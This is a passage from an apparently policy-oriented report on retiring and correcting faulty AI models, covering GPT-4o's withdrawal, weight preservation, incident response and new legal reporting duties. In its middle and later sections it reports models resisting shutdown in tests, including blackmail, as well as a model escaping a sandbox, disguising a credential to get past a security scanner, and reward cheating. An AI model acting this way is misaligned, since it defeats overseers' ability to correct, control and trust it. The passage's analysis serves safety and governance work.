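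GPT-4o's 0.1% share of users was still a large number of people. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates about 100,000 a day, and The Decoder suggests there could have been several times as many. Free users couldn't select GPT-4o, so if OpenAI counted them when calculating the 0.1%, the share among paying subscribers was higher.

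This time OpenAI went ahead with shutting down GPT-4o, even though more than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which called for Altman's retirement instead. Supporters of the model also sent thousands of messages during his appearance on a podcast. Some had formed romantic relationships with characters they had created in GPT-4o, and saw a shutdown on the day before Valentine's Day as a cruel joke. A Syracuse University researcher found clear emotional attachment in about 27% of the posts from the #Keep4o campaign, so many of the other posts may have made more practical complaints.

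#### The end dates

GPT-4o left ChatGPT's ordinary model menu in a day, but its other versions are taking much longer to disappear:

| Version or product | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | February 13, 2026 |
| `chatgpt-4o-latest` in the API | February 17, 2026 |
| Custom GPTs on business and education plans | April 3, 2026 |
| May 2024 snapshot in the API | October 23, 2026 |
| August and November 2024 snapshots in the API | January 14, 2027 |
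| Fine-tuned versions of the August 2024 snapshot on Azure | October 1, 2027 |

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that customers set up for particular tasks. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says that custom GPTs still using a retired model move automatically to the closest current one.

The staggered dates caused confusion. In November 2025, OpenAI gave three months' notice that it would withdraw `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API name for the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* made this sound like the end of GPT-4o in the API, although three dated snapshots remained available there.

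Microsoft followed a different schedule on Azure, where it moved standard deployments of the May and August 2024 snapshots of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 on March 31, 2026. In June, it still listed October 1 as the retirement date for both snapshots, perhaps because other kinds of deployment lasted longer. A business with a fine-tuned GPT-4o on Azure can keep using it for more than 19 months after ChatGPT users lost access to the model.

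### The argument for forced migration

Most retirements have little to do with faults. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A provider that withdraws a model because of a fault needs a different justification:

1. The provider can't adequately fix the fault in the old model.
2. The successor is better in that respect.
3. Leaving the old model in service does more harm than making people move.

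OpenAI had tried to fix GPT-4o without withdrawing it. It rolled back the April 2025 update and later rerouted sensitive conversations to other models, but officials still found the harm hard to contain. The Decoder argues that GPT-4o's tendency to mirror and encourage people made it both popular and dangerous. If so, fixing the model would have removed much of what its defenders wanted to keep.

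There is also good evidence that the successors were better. In the replays by Moore and colleagues, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviour less than a third as often as GPT-4o. But a new model can be worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra was, so a provider has to check each replacement for each fault. The result for GPT-5.4 is a poor guide to the behaviour of GPT-6 Luna, the cheaper model that OpenAI recommends to API customers leaving GPT-4o.

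It is much harder to show that GPT-4o did more harm than moving its users to another model. The Human Line Project, a support group, has collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, so it would probably account for most of the cases even if it were no worse than its rivals. Nobody has a comparable count of the people it helped. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona who called GPT-4o's removal "evil", told the *Journal* that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

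The small number of remaining users limited the total disruption from withdrawing GPT-4o, but it doesn't show whether withdrawal was right. The people who still chose the model after two newer generations were probably unusually attached to it. They had the most to lose from its removal, and may also have been the most exposed to its faults.

Forced migration also works only if people move to the successor. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that some users tried to recreate GPT-4o through the API, which still offered it. OpenAI's router for sensitive conversations did not appear to be active in the API, so by removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT first, the company may have driven some of its most attached users to a less protected version. To avoid this, a provider would have to withdraw the model from both at about the same time, either giving businesses much less notice or keeping the model in the chat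 product much longer.

### Objections to forced migration

#### Attached users

People who like a model's manner may see its replacement as a loss, even if the new model is more capable. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, four months after launching it. In the forum post *Restore 5.1 in ChatGPT*, a user asks OpenAI to keep improving its models but preserve the old one's core behaviour. Users of other companies' models can become attached too. In the summer of 2025, people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with eulogies and a "resurrection ritual", according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*.

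Stephanie Johnson, a psychologist interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that some users could grieve for GPT-4o as they would for a friend. She also thought that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practising social skills with a friendly chatbot. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist who was attached to her own GPT-4o character, feared that the shutdown could lead to suicides.

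This objection counts more against abrupt withdrawal than against withdrawal itself. If a model encourages dependence, keeping it available gives people more time to become dependent. A provider could close the model to new users first, give existing users several months' notice, and direct them to human support. The 15 days' notice OpenAI gave in early 2026 left little time for that, although many users must have guessed after August 2025 that the model would eventually be withdrawn.

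#### Businesses

When a lab withdraws a model, businesses that use it have to test the successor and repair whatever it breaks. In April 2025, Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained why the company had not yet deprecated o3-mini after releasing o4-mini, which it expected to be much better (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said OpenAI didn't want to force developers to swap models every few months, and he conceded that nobody can prevent regressions on every prompt, especially prompts that a customer has tuned to an older model's quirks.

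OpenAI shut down o3-mini and o4-mini on the same day, October 23, 2026. A business that had promptly moved from o3-mini to the better o4-mini had to move twice, while one that had stayed on o3-mini had to move only once. Frequent retirements therefore give customers a reason to delay upgrading, which means they also get any fixes in the newer model later.

GPT-6 Luna costs less per token than GPT-4o, but Digital Matters warns that switching to it can raise the total cost, slow replies and break older code that relies on function calls, because it reasons before answering by default. The last weeks of the notice period also fall over Christmas and New Year, when fewer staff are available to fix such problems.

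Some businesses will find no single replacement for a withdrawn model. Microsoft warns that changing a model's name in the code can silently change the format of answers and the way the model uses tools (summarised in news.baeke.info, 2026). In Microsoft's worked example, the customer ends up splitting its traffic between models instead of moving it all to the new one. On OpenAI's community forum, one customer asks the company to keep GPT-4.1 until a "Genuine Behavioral Replacement" exists, and another worries that losing an image model will spoil the visual identity of a game.

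Businesses have a strong claim to enough time for testing, but a weaker claim to keep a seriously faulty model indefinitely, because their customers bear much of the harm and usually can't choose the model. OpenAI may let some developers pay for dedicated capacity so that they can keep using a model after its shutdown date. This option would undermine a withdrawal made because of a dangerous fault.

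#### Researchers

Retirement also makes published experiments impossible to repeat. After January 14, for example, most outside researchers won't be able to run new tests on the snapshots of GPT-4o, the best-known sycophantic model. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs from a June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers can use saved outputs to check old claims, but not to find out how the model would answer a new question.

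Researchers need far less computing capacity than the public does, so a provider could answer this objection by keeping a retired model available to approved researchers. This would also work for models with serious faults, since the researchers would know about the faults and few vulnerable people would encounter them.

### Models that resist replacement

Anthropic also warns that the prospect of being replaced may lead models to misbehave. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) describes fictional test scenarios in which Claude Opus 4 learned that it might be taken offline and replaced. The model argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement did not share its values. It strongly preferred ethical methods, such as making its case to people, but when the scenario left no such option, it sometimes took harmful actions to avoid shutdown.

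Other companies' models have behaved badly in similar tests. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, put leading models in simulations where they faced shutdown. Some attempted blackmail, and some took actions that would have led to a person's death (Häggström, *On model weight preservation*).

The testers built these scenarios to leave the model with few acceptable choices, so the results show that such behaviour is possible but not how often it would occur during a real retirement. A model answering customers' questions usually cannot learn its retirement date or act on it. An agent with access to a company's email and servers might be able to do both, so the risk becomes more relevant as labs use their models for more of their own work.

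Anthropic responds partly by training models to react better to replacement and partly by making replacement less threatening. If models learn that retirement doesn't mean deletion, they may have less reason to resist it. This is plausible, but Anthropic offers no experiment to support it. A lab could test this by running the same scenarios with and without telling the model that its weights will be kept.

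Häggström objects to this reasoning even if the reassurance works. He argues that if people have to choose a policy to avoid provoking a dangerous AI, they should never have built and deployed it. This is a good argument against relying on reassurance as a safeguard, but a less persuasive one against adding it as an easy extra precaution, since labs have already deployed models that misbehave in these tests.

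Anthropic's more speculative concern is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally, and that retirement might affect these. Nobody knows whether they do. Häggström, who rejects the safety argument, thinks this possibility deserves some precaution.

### Preserved weights and retirement interviews

In November 2025, Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on. Storing weights is cheap because they are files. Serving a model to the public requires working hardware and software, and Anthropic says the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to the number it offers. Keeping the weights makes it possible to bring a model back, but doesn't give users and researchers access in the meantime.

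Before retiring a model, Anthropic also interviews it about its development and use, and asks what it would prefer for future models. The company keeps the transcripts with its own analysis but doesn't promise to act on the answers. In a trial with Claude Sonnet 3.6, the answers were mostly neutral about retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a support page for people changing models.

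The interviews are weak evidence of what a model wants, if it wants anything. Training shapes how a model talks about itself, and Anthropic acknowledges that the answers can depend on context and on whether the model believes the interview is genuine. Interviewers could check for this by asking each question in many ways and seeing which answers stay the same.

#### Claude Opus 3

Anthropic has done the most to preserve access to Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. It was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, and many people inside and outside the company were fond of its playful, philosophical manner. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that paying users of the Claude app can still choose the model, and that API customers can apply for access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally.

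In its interview, Opus 3 described itself as "at peace" with retirement and expressed interest in sharing its reflections outside conversations with users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company planned to post an essay each week for at least three months. Staff review the essays and can veto them but don't edit them. The model's agreement to Anthropic's suggestion is weaker evidence of a preference than an unprompted request would have been.

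Opus 3 was an easy choice for continued access. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its most aligned model when it came out in March 2024, so the company could satisfy the model's admirers without knowingly preserving a serious fault. GPT-4o's admirers were at least as devoted, but OpenAI had stronger reasons to remove that model. Anthropic hasn't promised to do the same for later models as it did for Opus 3, partly because of the cost.

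#### Keeping a dangerous model

Häggström's main objection is that a model might turn out to be far more dangerous than its developer thought. He argues that tests before release can miss abilities, and that a capable model might deliberately hide them. If Anthropic discovered, months after release, that a model was extremely good at designing biological weapons or improving itself, it would need to shut the model down quickly. If it kept the weights, an outsider might steal them, or an AI might copy them out. Häggström concludes that Anthropic should break its promise to keep the weights in that case, and that since the case is plausible, it shouldn't have made the promise.

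The added risk depends on how the lab stores the weights. A model in service has copies on many connected servers, so moving one copy to offline storage and deleting the rest would make theft harder than it was before. But the archive has to stay secure for much longer. If the chance of theft is q each year, the chance of at least one theft in T years is:

1 − (1 − q)ᵀ

If a withdrawn model has a 0.5% chance of being stolen each year, the chance that it is stolen within 20 years is almost 10%. A stolen model may matter less by then if newer models have the same abilities and society has built defences against those abilities, though nobody can count on that.

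Deleting a model also destroys the lab's best evidence of what went wrong. Anthropic investigated Mythos 5's misbehaviour partly by resuming its training from a saved checkpoint, which would have been impossible if the company had deleted everything. As a compromise, a reader of Häggström's essay proposes keeping the dangerous model in a secure offline facility, where safety researchers could study it until a set date for permanent deletion. Anthropic has promised to preserve every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, which rules out deleting any of them on a set date.

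## Choosing a response: severity, authority and legal duties

A lab often has to choose a remedy before it understands the fault, and someone needs the authority to order that remedy. Recent laws also require labs to report the most serious incidents and to document some changes to their models.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

The choice depends mainly on how much harm each failure does, how often it happens, whether anyone can undo the harm, how sure the lab is of the cause, and how many people use the model. Severity and frequency together give the harm per day, H. If a remedy has a probability q of working and costs users C a day in lost service or worse answers, then:

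Expected benefit per day = qH − C

The table applies this to a serious fault (H = 100) and a mild one (H = 20), using invented numbers.

| Remedy | Chance of working | Daily cost | Benefit, serious fault | Benefit, mild fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, cause uncertain | 40% | 5 | 35 | 3 |
| Rollback | 90% | 30 | 60 | −12 |
| Shutdown | 100% | 80 | 20 | −60 |
| Patch, cause known | 90% | 5 | 85 | 13 |

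While the cause of the serious fault is uncertain, rollback is the best choice, because the lab only needs to know that the old version doesn't have the fault. Once the lab finds the cause, it can replace the rollback with a patch. For the mild fault, rollback and shutdown would do more harm than good.

Doubling the number of users roughly doubles both the harm and the disruption, so the number of users matters less than it seems. It matters more for one-time costs, such as training and testing a patch. A patch that would be too expensive for a hundred users may be worth making for a hundred million.

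The formula works poorly when the harm is irreversible. A lab can lift an unnecessary pause the next day, but it can't restore a customer's deleted files or make a leaked password secret again. If an agent can do such damage, it makes sense to stop the model even on weak evidence and investigate afterwards.

### From limits on some users to full shutdown

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from cybersecurity to AI models. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone design a pathogen, but much of its scheme also suits less serious faults. The scheme works only if the developer controls access to the model, so it doesn't cover models whose weights people have downloaded.

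The scheme has five kinds of restriction:

| Restriction | Examples |
|---|---|
| Users | Block certain people, or admit only an approved list |
| Frequency | Cap the number of prompts per hour |
| Capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text a model can process, or stop customers fine-tuning it |
| Uses | Ban high-stakes applications, or cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, power off its hardware, or destroy it |

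A lab can combine responses. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and people use the resulting agents to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services.

Labs need to prepare in advance if they want to restrict access for only some users. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 because it couldn't restrict access by nationality.

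O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into four stages:

1. **Preparation:** the lab identifies threats, sets thresholds for action, decides who may act and arranges backups for customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis:** staff and software look for incidents, discard false alarms and pass serious cases upwards.
3. **Execution:** the lab contains the incident, perhaps by disabling an account, and then corrects the cause.
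4. **Recovery and follow-up:** the lab tests the repair, decides whether to restore service, and works out why it missed the problem.

#### Who can stop a model

The paper recommends that a lab's response plan state who has the authority to act, but lets each lab decide how to divide that authority. Labs have to automate some decisions, because a dangerous answer may reach the user before a person can read it, but people still have to handle cases that nobody anticipated.

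A lab can also give many people the power to stop a model. Any worker on Toyota's production line can halt production by pulling an Andon cord, and Amazon similarly lets customer support agents withdraw a product. In another of the paper's scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at night. An automatic limit cuts off most users. The head of the security team then shuts the model down, as the company's plan allows, while the chief executive is asleep.

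Giving more people the power to stop a model will probably cause more unnecessary stops. A lab can limit the disruption by letting many people pause a model briefly but requiring senior approval for a long shutdown. It could also require more evidence to restart a model than to stop it.

#### Customers who depend on the model

Shutting down a model becomes more disruptive as customers build products on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses could depend on either. Withdrawing a widely used model could break thousands of applications, and in some industries the failures could kill people. The lab would also lose revenue, perhaps to a less cautious competitor, so it has a financial reason to wait too long.

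O'Brien and colleagues suggest that labs reserve the right, in their contracts with customers, to restrict a model, and that they require backups for critical uses. A backup might be an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They concede that customers may not maintain adequate backups and that switching to a substitute can also break an application. An older model is a poor backup if it has the same fault.

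#### What labs have adopted

By 2026, leading labs used many of these measures, though not necessarily because of the paper. Anthropic restricts Mythos 5 to vetted partners and filters Fable 5's outputs, and OpenAI has an incident response plan. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier used in tests of unreleased models. When it detects an attempt to escape the test environment, it automatically blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

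Labs have also started to learn from each other's incidents. When OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sandbox, Anthropic responded by investigating its own tests and found that Claude models had reached real systems. Outside organisations also test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic asked them to take precautions, including checking before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed.

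There is less public evidence that labs have prepared for a sudden shutdown. Labs recommend successors when they retire a model on schedule, but in an emergency a customer may need a replacement within minutes. OpenAI's main public document on incident response doesn't mention backups for customers.

### OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) explains how the company intends to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers severe risks from cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Severe harm includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

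OpenAI's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which the framework summarises, covers a wider range of incidents. Reports can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff decide whether an event counts as a safety incident, rate its severity and notify the relevant teams. Response teams then contain it and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. OpenAI also checks whether it must report the incident to a government, then works on a lasting fix. It holds a retrospective only "if needed", whereas O'Brien and colleagues recommend a review after every incident.

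The framework is clearer about oversight than about who can stop a model:

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | Gives recommendations on whether a model's risks are acceptable |
| Response teams | Investigate and contain incidents |
| OpenAI OpCo LLC | Responsible for compliance with California's law |
| Board of OpenAI Ireland Limited | Oversees severe risks for EU purposes |
| Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | Reviews major changes to the framework |

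None of these descriptions gives a particular person or body the power to order an emergency pause. The unpublished response plan may do so, but outsiders can't tell whether an engineer on duty at night could shut down a public model.

#### When OpenAI revises a model report

For each model covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI writes a report on the model's severe risks and the measures against them. It promises to reassess those risks and update the report as appropriate if it has good reason to think its grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. This could happen after a serious incident, after further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, or after OpenAI connects the model to other systems in a way that raises the risk.

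OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice.

These rules leave gaps for alignment failures. If a lab discovers that a model deceives people but the model's capabilities haven't changed, the six-month check might not lead to a new report unless the discovery also undermined the original risk assessment. The check also covers only the most capable models, while many customers pin older ones. OpenAI releases major models every few months, so the exception for an imminent successor could apply often.

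### Pausing a model and restoring it

OpenAI followed most of the steps in this kind of plan in 2026, after the long-running model escaped its sandbox during internal use. It paused access to the model before it had a fix, and restored access only after adding new tests, further training and a monitor.

The monitor can pause a session, but the user decides whether to resume it. This makes false alarms less disruptive, but it relies on the user to recognise a real one. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious, then reduced unnecessary interruptions and made it easier for users to inspect what the model had done. In July, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks since it began restoring access.

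The evidence for restarting the model was reasonable for a small internal release but would be weak for a public one. OpenAI replayed only a small set of past situations, and the model didn't always attempt the same bad action again. The company gave no figures for how many bad actions the safeguards caught. It also didn't mention outside testers, whom O'Brien and colleagues recommend that labs ideally involve before restoring a model.

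#### Restarting in stages

OpenAI announced a broader slowdown in August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI then assessed individual workloads before letting them resume. Many stayed paused until the company could move them to more secure systems, and it gave priority to safety and alignment work.

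Anthropic also restarted its work in stages that summer. After the incidents in which Claude models reached real systems, it paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. It also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By August 31, most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending human review or a better classifier.

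In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and restored them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

Restarting in stages lets safe work continue and reduces the pressure to declare everything safe at once. But all these pauses affected the labs' own staff and outside testers rather than paying customers, so they are weak evidence that a lab would voluntarily pause a product that thousands of businesses depend on.

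### Legal duties after release

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detailed rules for developers who sign it.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Some duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

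New York has a similar law, the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large developers have to register by that date. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

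#### Deadlines for reporting incidents

| Rules | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 days for a death; 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment |
| California | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident; 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
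| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that a critical safety incident has occurred; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies New York's 72-hour reporting deadline as the main difference from California's law. A lab may have to report before it knows the cause, but both states let it amend the report later.

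Most of the alignment failures that labs have disclosed would probably not count as critical safety incidents in either state. The states' definition covers:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights, or from their theft or alteration
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds
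- death or injury resulting from loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The flattery in GPT-4o probably wouldn't qualify under the state laws, because the deaths that the *Times* linked to ChatGPT conversations were separate cases and flattery isn't loss of control in the ordinary sense. The EU code is broader because one death can be enough if the model's involvement led to it. OpenAI's long-running model comes closer to qualifying under the states' last category, since it disguised a credential to get past a security scanner. The developer is the first to judge whether that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

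The state reporting rules require large developers to publish a safety framework, describe in it how they respond to critical incidents, and follow it, but they don't specify which remedy to use. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties make the published promises more binding but also give labs a reason to keep them vague. The European Commission can go further and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

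#### When a fix creates new duties

In California, a developer has to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers also have to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's law has the same requirement. A system card can serve as the report, so an addendum like the one OpenAI published for its October 2025 update to GPT-5 might be enough.

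Neither law sets a threshold for a substantial modification, but large developers have to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a change qualifies. OpenAI's framework lists reasons to update its EU reports but doesn't define the American term. Changing one line in a system prompt would probably not qualify, while a long round of reinforcement learning might. A small patch is harder to classify, because a few thousand bad examples can change a model's behaviour far beyond the intended task.

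Further training can also bring a model under these laws for the first time. Operations used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the limit of 10²⁶. If a lab used 9.8 × 10²⁵ operations to build a model and another 3 × 10²⁴ to correct it, the total would be 1.01 × 10²⁶, just over the limit.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer's later training of a model counts as part of the same model's life cycle. Another company that modifies the model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Few business customers use close to that much when they fine-tune a large model.

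### Approving changes in advance

Medical device makers face a similar problem, because each significant change to a device may need a new regulatory review. In 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

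Under the FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices, a plan for updating a device should contain a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Suppose a program detects strokes in brain scans. Its maker might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners and release the update only if, on a separate set of scans, it finds at least as many strokes as the current version with no more false alarms.

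Unlike software that detects strokes, a language model does many different tasks, so a patch against flattery might improve the results of every test in the plan and still make the model worse at legal advice or programming. A plan also can't describe the fix for a fault that nobody has imagined, and a model that recognises the agreed tests might pass them without behaving better in real use. A plan that allowed any improvement to alignment would therefore give regulators little control.

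Plans would work better for changes with a narrow purpose and measurable side effects. A lab could get approval to retrain a jailbreak classifier on new attacks, provided that:

- it blocks at least 99% of the new attacks in a separate test
- it blocks no more than an extra 1 in 10,000 harmless requests
- no major group of customers, such as biology researchers, sees a much larger increase
- the lab releases it to 1% of traffic first and keeps the old version ready

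A regulator could set similar conditions for returning to an earlier version it had already reviewed. It would have more reason to examine each change to the main model's weights individually, at least until tests can predict side effects more reliably.

California and New York don't approve frontier models before release, so a plan there wouldn't save a lab from needing a second approval. The plan could still set out in advance which changes count as substantial. Developers now decide this themselves, and an outside reviewer could check whether their criteria are sensible.

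The same idea could help customers who pin a snapshot. Their contracts could let the provider make certain safety fixes that pass agreed tests, including some of the customer's own. The provider would have to give notice and let the customer return to the old version. Customers would then get urgent fixes without agreeing to every change the provider makes. If the old version had a dangerous fault, the provider would have to limit or remove the right to return to it.
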